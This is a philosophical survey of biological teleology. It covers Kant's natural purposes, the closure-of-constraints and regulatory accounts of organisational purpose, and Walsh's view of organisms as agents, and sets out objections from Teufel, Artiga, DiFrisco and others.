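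García-Valdecasas (2025), in *Living systems are targeted*, objects that field theory counts too many physical processes as teleological because it ignores the difference between "terminal" and "targeted" processes. Terminal processes run down to an end state. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* gives the examples of a thrown object falling to the ground, two magnets pulling together and sugar spreading through tea. Targeted processes use the same tendencies to stay away from equilibrium. A living cell, for instance, lets dissolved food drift in and uses it to rebuild the membrane that keeps the cell from dispersing like the sugar. García-Valdecasas argues that living things generate their own sources of guidance and are directed towards themselves as well as towards outside fields.

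Babcock and McShea's internal fields, which they had proposed the year before, answer part of this by allowing guidance to come from within an organism. But fields can be nested whether or not they help keep the whole arrangement in existence, so nesting alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. Field theorists could also accept that a falling stone is very slightly goal-directed. This fits their doubts about sharp divisions, but it gives up the contrast between the seedling and the river. García-Valdecasas suggests instead that they adopt the distinction between terminal and targeted processes, which would bring them closer to theories based on how organisms maintain themselves.

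### The Holy Grail and the empty mouse hole

In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor pointed out that people can pursue things that do not exist. King Arthur's knights searched for the Holy Grail, but they received no signals from it to correct their course. A seedling also cannot receive signals from the adult tree it has not yet become. As Nahas reports, Taylor also noticed that a clock would count as purposeful under the 1943 definition if it happened to break down at midnight on New Year's Day, because it would have reached a definite relation to an event.

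Requiring plasticity rules out the clock, since it would not have stopped at midnight under other circumstances. It also helps with Israel Scheffler's 1959 example of a cat crouching at a mouse hole with no mouse in it, because one can say that the cat *would* catch a mouse if there were one. But the cat would also drink a bowl of cream if someone put one by the hole, and it isn't waiting for cream.

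We can naturally say that something in the cat's brain represents the mouse, and something in the knights' brains represents the Grail. Mayr, with his programme, and the free-energy theorists, with their models, also appeal to inner representations, which solve the problem of absent goals. But goal-directedness then depends on what is inside the thing, and on whatever makes an inner state represent one outcome rather than another, so it is no longer just a pattern of behaviour.

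### Tea and the climate

By the tests of persistence and plasticity, a cup of tea has a goal. It reaches the temperature of the room however hot or cold it starts, and if someone reheats it, it cools again. Its temperature obeys the first equation above, with the room's temperature as x∗.

Nagel answered this kind of objection in 1977 by adding the condition that, in a goal-directed system, whatever corrects an error must be able to vary independently of the error. When a person is cold, her muscles may or may not shiver. But a warm cup in a cool room must lose heat, because the temperature difference itself makes the heat flow.

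This excludes the tea but not every similar case. Over hundreds of thousands of years, a warmer climate speeds up the weathering of rocks, which removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet again. A colder climate slows the weathering, and carbon dioxide from volcanoes builds up. The rate of weathering also depends on other things, such as how much fresh rock the mountains expose, so it can vary independently of the temperature. The Earth's climate therefore seems to pass Nagel's test, yet few people think that it is trying to stay warm. Someone who finds it absurd to call the climate goal-directed needs a condition that isn't about regulation.

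### Whose goal is it?

Several European philosophers thought that cybernetics had left out the being that has the goal. Hans Jonas compared a ship steered by a pilot with one that steers itself by feedback. When there is a pilot, we attribute the purpose to the pilot, not to the pilot and ship together. If purpose were only feedback, we should attribute it to the whole loop of sensors, rudder and hull. And if the pilot is only following orders, the purpose belongs to whoever gave them. As Nahas reconstructs the argument, the search for the being that has the purpose ends only when we reach one with concerns of its own.

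Jonas also returned to the patient with the glass of water. The machine and the patient both swing too widely, but the patient wants a drink and doesn't get one. The French physician and philosopher Georges Canguilhem similarly held that people are ill because they feel sick, not because a doctor finds that they differ from the average. A patient with a tremor may also find a new way of living within narrower limits, perhaps by using both hands. Canguilhem's student Gilbert Simondon added that a steady state is an end for a thermostat but only a means for an organism, which also changes its own structure as it develops.

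Nahas concludes from these critics that a theory of purpose must include an agent who has the goal and benefits from reaching it. He thinks cybernetic and teleonomic accounts of organisms both rely on a comparison with artefacts, whose purposes presuppose an agent. This is a good objection to calling the torpedo's purpose intrinsic. The torpedo steers itself, but the navy chose the target, and hitting it destroys the torpedo. The objection is weaker against someone who claims only to explain how a thing stays on course, since that explanation is the same whoever chose the course.

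Jonas also wrote that "to be" is the organism's intrinsic goal, because an organism exists only as long as it keeps taking in material and rebuilding itself. A torpedo can lie in a store for years and still be a torpedo, whereas a mouse that stops breathing soon keeps only the shape of a mouse. But Jonas did not believe that an observer without a body could discover this goal by studying the chemistry. He thought we recognise purpose in other living things only because we know from our own case what it is like to be alive. A biologist can hardly use that knowledge to test whether an oak has a purpose.

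## The view that self-maintaining organisation makes purpose intrinsic

Some philosophers and theoretical biologists now argue that an organism has a purpose of its own because its parts keep one another in existence. They take the idea from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), although Kant denied that science could establish that anything in nature has a purpose. Jonas doubted that anyone could discover an organism's purpose by studying its chemistry, which is roughly what these philosophers and biologists try to do.

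### A tree and a watch

Kant writes in section 64 that if we found a regular hexagon in the sand of a deserted island, we would conclude that someone had drawn it. The hexagon's purpose comes only from that person. Kant thinks a thing can have a purpose by nature only if it is "cause and effect of itself", which he explains with the example of a tree. A tree produces other trees of its kind. It also produces itself, since it grows by turning what it absorbs into wood and leaves. Its parts also keep one another alive. The tree grows the leaves, but the leaves also feed the tree, and a tree that repeatedly loses its leaves dies.

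In section 65, Kant turns this into two conditions. The first is that the parts exist, and have the form they have, only because of their relation to the whole. A watch meets this condition, because nobody would cut a tiny toothed wheel to exactly that size except to fit a watch. The second is that the parts produce one another and so make up the whole. A watch fails this one, because one wheel moves another but doesn't make it, and a watch neither repairs itself nor makes other watches. For Kant, the power to do these things separates organisms from machines.

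### Why Kant made purpose a guide for inquiry

Kant thought that a mechanical explanation starts from the parts and shows how they produce the whole under the laws of physics. We can explain a sandbank this way, by the action of wind and water on sand. A tree also seems to need an explanation that runs from the whole to the parts, since its leaves are as they are because of the tree they belong to. But a whole cannot shape its parts before it exists. The only familiar solution is for someone to plan the whole first, as a watchmaker does.

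This leads Kant to two principles that seem to contradict each other, which he calls an antinomy:

- We must judge all material things to be possible by merely mechanical laws.
- We cannot judge some material things to be possible by merely mechanical laws, and need final causes to understand them.

Kant treats these as rules for investigators. If they were claims about the world, one of them would have to be false. A physiologist should look for physical causes everywhere, but she should also assume that each organ is for something, because this helps her decide what to look for. Harvey's question about what the valves in the veins are for is an example. Kant calls such an assumption "regulative", meaning that it guides an inquiry without being one of its findings.

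Kant stopped there because he thought that we cannot conceive of a purpose in nature without conceiving of an intention behind it. The intention would have to be God's, and natural science can't investigate God. His view resembles Boyle's claim that a thing must know an end to act for it, but it is weaker because it concerns what human beings are able to think rather than what ends require. Kant also admitted that an organism's way of organising itself is "not analogous with any causality that we know", so even the comparison with a designer fits badly. He thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain even a blade of grass by natural laws that no intention had ordered.

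### Keeping Kant's limit or dropping it

Gambarotto and Nahas (2022), in *Teleology and the Organism*, divide Kant's modern followers into two groups. The heuristic group agrees with Kant that purpose is only a useful guide for finding mechanical explanations. Many of its members think Darwin gave the mechanical explanation of organisms that Kant had ruled out. According to Ernst Mayr, for example, natural selection explains mechanically why organisms look designed, so biologists can keep asking what an organ is for without believing in anything beyond the mechanism.

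Gambarotto and Nahas point out that treating purpose as a useful tool is a much weaker position than Kant's. Kant thought that reason compels us to see organisms as purposive, whereas a biologist can stop using a tool when she no longer needs it. If purpose is only a useful tool, the position has little to do with Kant. But if we really are compelled to see organisms as purposive, we need an explanation of what compels us. It might be a fact about human psychology, but the experiments in which people accept purpose-based explanations under time pressure give shaky support for that.

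The other group, which Gambarotto and Nahas call naturalistic, thinks that Kant found a real feature of organisms but stopped short of asserting that it was real. The philosopher Friedrich Schelling said in 1797 that organisms appear purposive because they are. G. W. F. Hegel called the distinction between outer and inner purposiveness one of Kant's great services to philosophy, but rejected the view that inner purposiveness lies only in how we judge. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* summarises Hegel's reply to the antinomy as the view that mechanical explanations of living things presuppose purposes. For instance, an anatomist who describes how a valve works has already distinguished it from the surrounding tissue by what it does for the animal.

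Alicia Juarrero-Roqué argued in 1985 that Kant was held back by Newton's physics, in which causes always act on a thing from outside. Physicists have since learned how systems through which energy flows can form and maintain an orderly pattern. This removes one of Kant's reasons for not asserting that organisms have intrinsic purposes, because science can now explain self-organisation. His other reason remains, since a scientist might explain how an organism organises itself without finding any purpose in it.

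### From self-making to purpose

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who gave Kant's circle a chemical form, took that position. In the early 1970s they introduced the term "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes, inside a physical boundary, that keeps producing the components that carry out those processes. In their basic example, a cell, the metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the molecules of the metabolism close enough together to react.

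Maturana and Varela called living systems "purposeless" machines. According to García-Valdecasas's *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2021), they held that purposes belong only to an observer's description. Varela changed his mind near the end of his life, under the influence of Jonas. In an article published in 2002, after Varela's death, he and Andreas Weber argued that living things have purposes of their own. Jonas had pointed out that metabolism does more than supply energy. Unlike an engine's fuel, an animal's food becomes part of the body that digests it. Weber and Varela adopted Jonas's view that an organism's goal is to exist, and believed that autopoiesis described how it reaches that goal.

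Ezequiel Di Paolo objected in 2005 that this was a break with the original theory. He thought theorists should describe an organism without mentioning purposes and then show how purposes follow. That seems a fair demand. The description of the cell had not changed since the 1970s, so if it implied no purposes then, Weber and Varela needed an argument that it implied them now. Jonas had given them an interpretation of metabolism, but someone who sees no purpose in a cell need not accept it.

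### Constraints, dependence and closure

There was another problem with autopoiesis. Many things in nature go round in circles, and the theory did not explain clearly how a cell's circle differs from the rest. Rain fills rivers, rivers fill the sea, the sea feeds the clouds and the clouds bring rain, but hardly anyone thinks that the water is keeping itself going for a purpose. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, try to identify the difference by distinguishing processes from constraints. A process is a change in which something alters, forms or gets used up. A constraint affects how a process goes but comes through it unaltered. Their definition is roughly this:

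> C is a constraint on the process A → B at time scale τ if (1) at that time scale the process goes differently with C than without it, and (2) the features of C that make the difference stay the same throughout the process.

Blood vessels meet both conditions. They allow oxygen to reach the neighbourhood of every cell, when it would otherwise only spread slowly through the body, and they keep their shape while it travels. An enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, also meets both conditions. It changes briefly when it binds to the molecules it works on, but returns to its original state by the end of the reaction. The same reaction could happen without the enzyme, but it might take centuries, which would be too slow to be of use to a cell.

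The time scale matters because nothing in a body lasts forever. Vessels change over months and enzymes break down, so each is a constraint only over some periods. Something has to repair or replace them, which makes them dependent on other constraints. One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that produces or maintains the features the first needs to work. For example, an enzyme depends on ribosomes, the structures in a cell that assemble proteins. The ribosomes build the enzyme without being used up.

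A set of constraints is *closed* when it meets three conditions:

1. Each constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set.
2. Each has at least one other constraint in the set that depends on it.
3. The set does not split into two separate sets that are each closed.

"Directly" means that the process the other constraint channels is the last step in producing the feature. A closed set still exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings all the time, and it relies on outside conditions that it does nothing to maintain.

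The water cycle fails the test because each stage turns into the next. Rain, for example, becomes river water instead of remaining rain while directing how a river forms.

### Heart, vessels and lungs

Three organs are enough to show how closure works.

| Constraint | What it channels | How long this takes | What its upkeep requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | Chemical energy in its muscle into the movement of blood | About a second | Oxygen from the lungs, which the vessels bring to the heart muscle |
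| Vessels | Blood, with its oxygen, to the tissues | About a minute | The flow of blood from the heart, and oxygen from the lungs |
| Lungs | Oxygen from the air into the blood | A few seconds | Blood, which the heart pumps and the vessels carry |

Montévil and Mossio treat the heart's structure as the constraint. This structure includes the arrangement of the heart's fibres and the way electrical signals spread through it, and it is practically the same after a beat as before. The heart may not look like a constraint, because it seems to give its own energy to the blood, but they reply that the energy comes from chemicals in the muscle cells, which do get used up.

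Over weeks, however, proteins in the heart break down and its cells build new ones, which they can do only if blood brings them oxygen. So the heart is a constraint over the second a beat takes and a product over the weeks its repair takes. An organism's parts can therefore produce one another without any of them having to exist before itself, because this week's heart helps to maintain the lungs, which help to maintain next week's heart.

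Each organ depends on the other two, which satisfies the first two conditions if we ignore the word "directly". The third also holds, because splitting three organs into two sets would leave one of them alone, and a single organ can't depend on another member of its set.

The example is heavily simplified. Ribosomes in the heart's cells carry out the later steps of its repair, so on the strict definition the heart depends on the lungs only indirectly. Montévil and Mossio also reserve the word "closure" for the largest set of constraints that depend on one another, which in a mammal means a large part of the body. They admit that nobody has a complete list of these constraints for any organism.

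### From closure to purpose

An animal's breathing helps to keep its lungs in existence, whereas a ball rolling down a ramp does nothing to maintain the ramp. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, base their case for intrinsic purpose on this difference. Because an organism's constraints form a closed set, the effects of its activity help to bring about the conditions under which it can exist, which they call self-determination. An organism therefore exists partly because of what it does, and to explain something by its effects is to explain it teleologically. They conclude that an organism has a purpose of its own, to maintain the conditions of its existence, and that its organs have functions because they contribute to this purpose.

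*With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes the argument as a reversal of Kant. Kant thought we could understand the parts' activity only by supposing a plan of the whole. Mossio and Bich start from the parts' activity and treat the whole as just the pattern of dependence that the parts maintain.

On this view the end comes from the organism and benefits it, and the organism's own activity brings it about. Cuciniello's two-legged goat is not defective if its body does everything its life requires. A light-sensitive pit had a function in the first animal to have one, before any descendants inherited it, because it helped to keep alive the animal that maintained it. Steering gives a torpedo no purpose of its own, because hitting the ship does nothing to maintain the torpedo. *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich 2024) also reports a common criticism of the selected-effect theory, that natural selection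 can only work on organisms that are already keeping themselves alive.

The argument relies on Wright's idea that a thing has a purpose if it is there because of what it does. Boorse used the example of a leaking hose to show that this is too broad. Closure excludes the hose, because the escaping gas stops the scientist from mending the leak but doesn't build or repair anything that the leak needs. It is harder to explain why closure should amount to purpose. A follower of Cummins could accept every fact about the heart, vessels and lungs and still say that staying alive is simply one of the many things an organism can do, and one we happen to find interesting.

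Mossio and Bich can reply that this capacity is special whether or not anyone is interested in it, since an organism without it wouldn't exist to have any others. That is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but it is less clear that it creates a standard by which a heart can fail. If a fish's heart stops, the fish dies, and the organisational theorist says that the heart has failed because the fish's existence depended on it. The philosopher Luca Corti has challenged this step from what an organism needs to what its parts ought to do, and Cuciniello calls the matter contentious and leaves it aside. Samuel Cusimano and Beckett Sterner raise a different worry, that whether a system shows closure can depend on how a scientist chooses to model it. If they are right, we may still be reading purposes into nature, as Spinoza suspected, through our choice of models.

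### Regulation

Bich now thinks that the argument he made with Mossio was too permissive, because it did not clearly exclude very simple systems. A riverbed channels the water and the water cuts the bed, so a river seems to have at least one constraint that its own activity maintains. Flames and some chemical patterns raise the same difficulty. He also thinks the argument left too much out, because it described an organism as a set of parts that just keep working. Real cells switch their activities on and off. For example, they divide only at some times and make a given protein only under certain conditions.

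He therefore adds regulatory control, in which some constraints respond to conditions and adjust what other constraints do. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, can live on lactose, but making the enzymes that digest it is wasteful when there is none around. A protein called the lac repressor sits on the bacterium's DNA and blocks the genes for these enzymes. When lactose enters the cell, a substance made from it binds to the repressor, which then comes off the DNA. If glucose, the cell's preferred food, is scarce, the cell then makes the enzymes in quantity. The repressor controls whether the cell makes other constraints, the enzymes, without digesting anything itself. The cell has to produce the repressor too.

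Bich uses this to distinguish between serving, having and pursuing a purpose. Following Jonas, he says a feedback device on its own only serves a purpose, whereas an organism has one because its activity maintains its own existence. A regulated organism also pursues its purpose, because it changes what it does so as to stay alive. He calls these changes "decisions", but he means only that they depend on the state of the cell and its surroundings. The new version excludes rivers, because a river has no separate part that adjusts its other parts. Whether it excludes ecosystems is less certain, because some theorists think they are closed, and Bich says nobody has yet shown that they could not be regulated as well.

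Regulation also allows for mistakes. Biologists often switch on a bacterium's genes for digesting lactose with a chemical that resembles lactose but that the bacterium can't break down. The bacterium then uses energy making enzymes that don't help it. In the original version, an organism achieves its purpose as long as it is alive, so nothing it survives can count as a mistake. Bich can say that the bacterium has responded wrongly, because its regulation is supposed to help maintain it and here does not.

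But this depends on knowing what the repressor is supposed to respond to. Corti asks what determines the normal range of a regulating part. The obvious answer is that natural selection favoured bacteria whose repressors responded to lactose, in which case the standard again comes from the bacterium's ancestors.

### Can a whole cause its own parts?

The philosopher Thomas Teufel thinks that the project fails at an earlier stage, because nothing can be cause and effect of itself in the way it requires. His argument, which Cuciniello sets out in detail, begins with two assumptions that he finds in mechanism. One is that a whole is the sum of its parts, so if the parts change, it is no longer the same whole. The other is that parts make up a whole at a given moment but a whole does not make up its parts. He then gives three requirements for a natural purpose:

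- **Mereological** (concerning parts and wholes): the whole must exist before the parts that it affects.
- **Teleological**: the whole that acts must be the same as the whole that results.
- **Causal**: the whole must not be both the cause and the effect of its own effects.

Teufel argues that a theory can meet any two of these only by giving up the third. If a mouse replaces some proteins in its liver between Monday and Friday, Monday's mouse produces the new proteins. If Friday's mouse is the same whole, then the mouse is both the cause and the effect of those proteins, so the causal requirement fails. If Friday's mouse is a different whole because it contains different proteins, the teleological requirement fails, because one thing has then produced another, which Teufel says "walks and quacks like good old mechanism". The remaining option is that the whole that acts is something over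 and above its parts, but then the mereological requirement fails. He concludes that intrinsically purposive things in nature are a myth.

Cuciniello answers that the whole, on her reading of Montévil and Mossio, is the set of relations between the constraints, not a sum of materials. On Monday the mouse affects its liver through these relations, since what the liver can do depends on the blood it receives and on the state of the other organs. On Friday the proteins are new but the relations are the same, so the whole is the same, and it still consists only of parts standing in certain relations. She accepts that the mouse is in a sense its own cause, but this involves no influence from the future.

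Teufel could reply, as he does to an earlier proposal by Peter McLaughlin, that this keeps the whole the same in name only. But his first assumption is very demanding, since it implies that no mouse survives from Monday to Friday, whether or not mice have purposes. Biologists have no reason to count mice that way. It is also not obvious why ending up with mechanism should be a problem for the organisational theorist. Mossio and Bich want purpose to be compatible with mechanism, so they can say that it consists in a special arrangement of ordinary causes. Teufel's argument works best against someone who wants the whole organism to exert a force in addition to those of its parts.

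The defence works only if the relations between the constraints stay the same. Cuciniello concludes that the original version gives a scientifically respectable account of purpose, but that it is a theory of physiology, the workings of a body that already exists. She thinks that the regulative version describes organisms better but is less secure. It lets the relations change, so her answer to Teufel no longer applies. And if the regulators' settings come from evolution, then so do the goals they set for the organism.

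### Is it the selected-effect theory again?

Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue in a 2016 paper that the organisational account is itself an etiological account, one that explains a trait's function by the trait's history. They point to traits that benefit only the next generation. Sperm, for example, do nothing to keep a male alive, so they have no function on the account's original definition. Defenders could treat parents and offspring as one organisation that maintains itself across generations, and Cristian Saborido and colleagues have proposed something similar. Artiga and Martínez think that any plausible solution makes a trait's function depend on what earlier traits of its kind did, as the selected-effect theory does, and that the organisational account has no real advantage over that theory.

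The charge is less surprising than it sounds, because Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) introduced the account in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* as a combination of the two older approaches. They wanted a function to explain why a part exists, as it does for selected-effect theorists, and to be something the part contributes to the organism now. The first aim brings in some history, because a heart's present pumping can't explain why the heart exists now. Even in the example of the three organs, last week's pumping helped to maintain this week's heart.

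Still, what a heart did last week is different from how hearts evolved. The selected-effect theory requires a population in which some variants did better than others, while the organisational theory requires only that one animal's heart has been helping to maintain the animal that maintains it. If an organism had no ancestors, its parts would have no functions on the first theory, but on the second they would acquire them almost as soon as the organism began to keep itself alive. So the claim that the two theories are the same seems too strong for hearts. It is much more convincing for sperm, because there the organisational theory also relies on earlier generations.

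### Tadpoles, embryos and seeds

An acorn's growth into an oak, the kind of case Aristotle had in mind, is awkward for a theory that bases purpose on self-maintenance. So is a tadpole's development, because at a certain stage its body breaks down its own tail and gills. If the tadpole's purpose is to maintain the organisation it has, it seems to be working against that purpose.

Bich and Derek Skillings accept that a tadpole does not exist for the sake of a frog. In their view, development has no intermediate stages. A tadpole is a complete organism that maintains itself as a tadpole, and development is a series of changes that the organism regulates while staying alive. This avoids treating young animals as unfinished adults. But, as the philosopher Tiago Rama objects, what a tadpole needs to survive today doesn't explain why it turns into a frog. Some of its regulators have to be set in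 advance for that change, which again raises the question of what set them.

Very early embryos are even harder to fit in. Laura Nuño de la Rosa argued in 2010 that a vertebrate embryo is not a self-maintaining whole at every stage. A fertilised egg is well integrated, but after it divides, the new cells at first depend very little on one another, and for a time the embryo can still split into twins. Organs that maintain one another appear only later. Bich and Skillings reply that development starts only once the cells have formed a single multicellular organism, and that until then a single cell has been reproducing. Their reply is consistent, but it means that what embryologists study in the first days after fertilisation isn't yet development. Nuño de la Rosa instead says that the embryo has a purpose of Aristotle's kind, directed at what it will become, and that the grown animal has one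 of Kant's kind.

Reproduction raises the same problem at the other end of life. A sugar beet missed at harvest spends its second summer turning its stored sugar into flowers and seeds, then dies. Flowering is as regular and well regulated as anything else the beet does, but it does not keep the beet alive. Rama treats maintenance, development and reproduction as separate goals, none of which explains the others. Cuciniello suggests looking at a longer stretch of time and treating the whole lineage as the thing that maintains itself. She notes that Kant's tree already produced itself in this way, by producing other trees. The purpose of the flowers would then be to continue the lineage rather than to maintain this beet. Anyone who thinks that setting seed is a goal of this particular beet has to accept that an organism can have goals other than its own survival.

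## The view that organisms are agents whose goals explain what they do

Denis Walsh, a philosopher of biology at the University of Toronto, calls organisms, including plants and bacteria, agents because he thinks that their goals help to explain their activities, and that biologists can discover the goals by watching how the activities change with circumstances. Unlike the organisational theorists, he doesn't derive an organism's goals from the need to keep itself in existence, so he can accept that a sugar beet has the goal of setting seed even though it dies afterwards.

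### Three ways of coping with shade

Leaves absorb most of the red light that reaches them but reflect or let through most of the far-red light, which people can barely see. A plant with close neighbours therefore gets relatively little red light. When the share of red light falls, more of the plant's phytochrome, a light-sensitive pigment, changes into its inactive form. This frees certain proteins to switch on genes for growth, and the stem lengthens.

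Growing taller helps a plant only if its neighbours are short enough to overtake. In 2017 Michal Gruntman and colleagues tested whether creeping cinquefoil, a low plant that spreads by runners, responds differently depending on whether it can outgrow its neighbours. They imitated neighbours with strips of transparent green filter of different heights and densities.

| Imitation neighbours | What would help the plant | What the plants did |
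|---|---|---|
| Short and dense | Growing above them | Grew tallest |
| Tall and dense | Making better use of dim light | Made the most leaf area for the leaf's weight |
| Tall and sparse | Spreading sideways into a gap | Tended to grow longer runners |

A plant among short, dense neighbours grows tall. If the neighbours were too tall to overtake, it would grow less in height and make thinner leaves. If they were tall with gaps between them, it would probably spread sideways. In each case the plant does roughly what getting enough light requires. So, by Walsh's reasoning, it grows tall *because* that is the way to get light, and it would do something else if getting light required it.

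Walsh (2012), in *Mechanism and purpose*, argues that any scientific explanation must provide an invariance relation, which is a dependence of one thing on another that holds over a range of conditions, and a description that makes this dependence intelligible. In a mechanistic explanation, how a plant's stem grows depends on the state of its phytochrome, and the description traces the steps between them. In an explanation by goals, the plant's response depends on what getting light requires, and the description shows how the response gets it more light.

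Walsh accepts that the mechanistic explanation is complete, in that every step in the lengthening of the stem has a physical cause. But he thinks that some events must be "explained twice over" to be properly understood (quoted in Cuciniello). The two explanations don't compete, because the goal is not an extra force acting on the stem. The mechanism explains how this plant grew tall, while the goal explains why plants in different kinds of shade respond so differently.

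Water flows downhill at each point, whether or not that leads to the sea. Yet a river also seems to pass Walsh's test. It would have gone round a hill in its way, so its course appears to depend on what reaching the sea requires. This dependence fails when the downhill route leads to an inland basin. The Okavango, in southern Africa, flows into a plain in Botswana and never reaches the sea.

The cinquefoil's responses fit its goal in more varied conditions, but they also have limits. A botanist can use a far-red lamp to make many kinds of plant stretch when they already have plenty of light. Their growth then depends on the light's colour rather than on what they need to do to get light. Walsh can reply that causal relations also have limits. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it only until it is overloaded. The reply is fair, but it makes the difference between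 the plant and the river a matter of how wide the range of conditions is, and it's hard to say how wide a range a goal requires.

### Absent goals, minds and values

Walsh uses this account to answer three old arguments against teleology. The first is Buridan's, that a goal can't explain anything because it doesn't exist yet. Walsh replies that this would be a problem only if the goal had to cause the means. The plant's capacity to respond in different ways already exists, and we can observe it before the plant reaches any goal.

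Walsh's view requires non-causal explanations, and some philosophers doubt that there are any. Nahas compares Walsh's explanations with equilibrium explanations. We can explain why a marble is at the bottom of a bowl by saying that it would have ended up there from any starting point, without describing the path it took. The marble has no goal, so the comparison addresses only the doubt about whether non-causal explanations exist.

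According to the second argument, only a mind can direct anything towards an absent goal, by representing it. Walsh treats goal-directedness as a feature of behaviour, whether or not a mind produces it. Even in Buridan's example, an intention to hear mass explains the old woman's walk only if she is disposed to adjust her route to get there, for instance by going to the side door when the front one is locked. So representing a goal isn't enough, and Walsh thinks it isn't necessary either. The cat at the empty mouse hole is harder for him to explain, because the flexibility of its behaviour doesn't show whether it is waiting for a mouse or for cream.

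The third argument is that goals bring values into science, since a goal implies that some means are the right ones. Walsh accepts that goals set standards but thinks these standards are only conditional. A burglar who wants to get in unseen ought to wait until dark, and we can say so without approving of burglary. In the same way, a plant that needs more light and has short neighbours ought to grow taller. This keeps the biologist's own values out of the explanation. But it doesn't show that reaching the light is good for the plant, which matters if an intrinsic purpose must serve the thing that has it.

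### Ways of life

Nahas defends a version of Walsh's approach, which he calls the ecological account, but thinks it is incomplete. It allows for many explanations that appeal to goals but risks saying too little about which things it applies to. Organisational theorists have a detailed view of what physically makes an organism purposive, but he thinks they recognise too few of these explanations.

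He therefore proposes that an agent is a system that pursues a way of life, meaning that its many goal-directed activities fit together over its whole life cycle. Leaf-tailed geckos, for example, stay flat against a tree by day, where their shape and colouring camouflage them, and hunt insects at night. Keeping still and hunting have different goals but belong to one way of life. Similarly, a beet's way of life includes storing sugar in its first year and using it to make seeds in its second, so flowering needs no special treatment. The proposal also gives a reason not to count the Earth's climate as an agent, because the climate stays within limits but has no life cycle.

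A way of life must be more than whatever an organism happens to do, because otherwise no organism could fail at it. If it belongs to the species, a two-legged goat fails at it even if the goat feeds itself and raises young, because the standard comes from other goats. If it belongs to the individual, that goat succeeds, but it is less clear what a seedling that withers in its first week has failed to do.

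In 1981 the philosopher Michael Ruse called the comparison with artefacts "the key to biological teleology". Nahas thinks this reverses the order of explanation, because an artefact's purpose presupposes an agent. On his view, to state a thing's function is to explain why it takes part in some goal-directed activity, and so how it contributes to an agent's goal. A knife is for cutting because cutting contributes to what the cook is trying to do. Egyptian vultures throw stones at ostrich eggs to crack them, and by this definition the stones have a function too, although nobody made them. The definition may be too broad, because a nose that holds up a reader's glasses contributes to her goal, and so seems to have that function while she reads.

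### Reaching for the wrong place

Walsh says little about what a goal consists of inside an animal. Barandiaran and Rama (2025), in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, offer an answer for behaviour. An animal has many small routines that link perception and movement, such as turning towards a sound or closing a hand on what it touches. A goal, in their view, is a constraint on how these routines combine. It is a temporary attractor, a pattern that the animal's perceptions and movements tend to settle into for a while. Goals are nested in other goals, and ultimately connect to how the animal maintains itself.

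They set three requirements for behaviour to count as goal-directed:

- The animal starts an action that relates to a particular goal.
- It adjusts the action to disturbances, or tries another way.
- It stops for a reason connected with the goal, because it has succeeded or given up, or else it persists because it hasn't succeeded yet.

The last requirement excludes the marble, which stops at the bottom of the bowl but doesn't then turn to something else.

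Their main example is a mistake that babies make at around eight to twelve months. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and each time the baby reaches for it and finds it. Then, as the baby watches, the experimenter hides the toy in place B. After a short delay, the baby reaches for A again. Jean Piaget, who discovered this, thought that babies of that age didn't yet understand that objects exist independently of their own actions. But in 1999 Linda Smith, Esther Thelen and colleagues found that babies who had been sitting for the earlier trials mostly reached correctly if someone stood them up before the toy was hidden in B. This suggests that the mistake depends a lot on a habit of reaching from a particular posture.

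Barandiaran and Rama argue that the baby meets all three requirements and still goes wrong, because its routines and goals are not coordinated. The routine of reaching for A developed as a way to get the toy but now works against that goal. The standard for error therefore comes from the baby's own goals and habits. Applying it doesn't require knowing what reaching did for the baby's ancestors, as a selected-effect theory would.

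This is a good account of how behaviour can fail by the animal's own standard, but it is less useful for plants. The plant's growth under the far-red lamp is well coordinated, and goes wrong only because the lamp gives a misleading cue. A sceptic who thinks that only minds have goals can also accept everything Barandiaran and Rama say about babies, because babies have minds.

### Whether the whole organism controls anything

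Some supporters of agency make a stronger claim than Walsh's argument about shade requires. Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Walsh himself wrote in 2022 that an organism as a whole regulates its parts in pursuit of its goals. DiFrisco and Gawne reply in *Biological agency* (2025) that this is "not a well-formed causal statement". They think close study of anything an organism does always shows that particular parts control it.

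One of their examples is the daily rhythm of mammals, which depends largely on a small group of neurons at the base of the brain. In 1990, Martin Ralph and colleagues destroyed these neurons in hamsters and replaced them with tissue from other hamsters, some of which had a mutation that shortened their daily cycle to about 20 hours. The animals that recovered a rhythm had the donor's rhythm rather than their own.

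DiFrisco and Gawne also argue that nobody could test the claim that the whole is in control. To find out whether one thing causes another, an experimenter changes the first and looks for a change in the second. But she can't change a whole yeast cell without changing its parts. Crushing or moving the cell affects everything at once, so it doesn't show what controls cell division in particular. Changing one protein or the temperature tests only a part or a property.

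Supporters of agency often point out that parts behave differently in different surroundings, so explaining them requires looking at the whole. A stem cell, for instance, becomes different kinds of cell depending on the tissue around it. DiFrisco and Gawne answer that biologists already account for this by including the tissue's signals in the mechanism. They also accept that large-scale properties can affect small parts. The voltage across a nerve cell's membrane opens and closes channels in the membrane, which in turn change the voltage, but nobody would call the voltage an agent.

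The geneticist Kevin Mitchell and his former student Henry Potter believe in agency but agree with part of this criticism. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) argues that animals, including people, control their behaviour for reasons of their own. He denies that there is good evidence for the literal claim that a developing organism purposively controls its own development. Potter and Mitchell object that a system can be holistic, in that its parts all affect one another, without anything being in charge of it, as is the case with the weather. A person deciding whether to move house weighs reasons and can change her mind, but an embryo does nothing obviously comparable.

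One reply on Walsh's behalf is that the contributions of parts in a complex system can't be separated. Naidoo (2023) explains in *What does it mean to be an agent?* that removing one part changes what the others do, so the experimenter can't work out how much that part contributed before. This is a difficulty for some experiments, but it doesn't show that the organism is the right unit. *Forces, friction and fractionation*, a review of Walsh's 2015 book, raises this doubt. If genes, tissues and surroundings all depend on one another, one might as well conclude that no single cause is more important than the rest.

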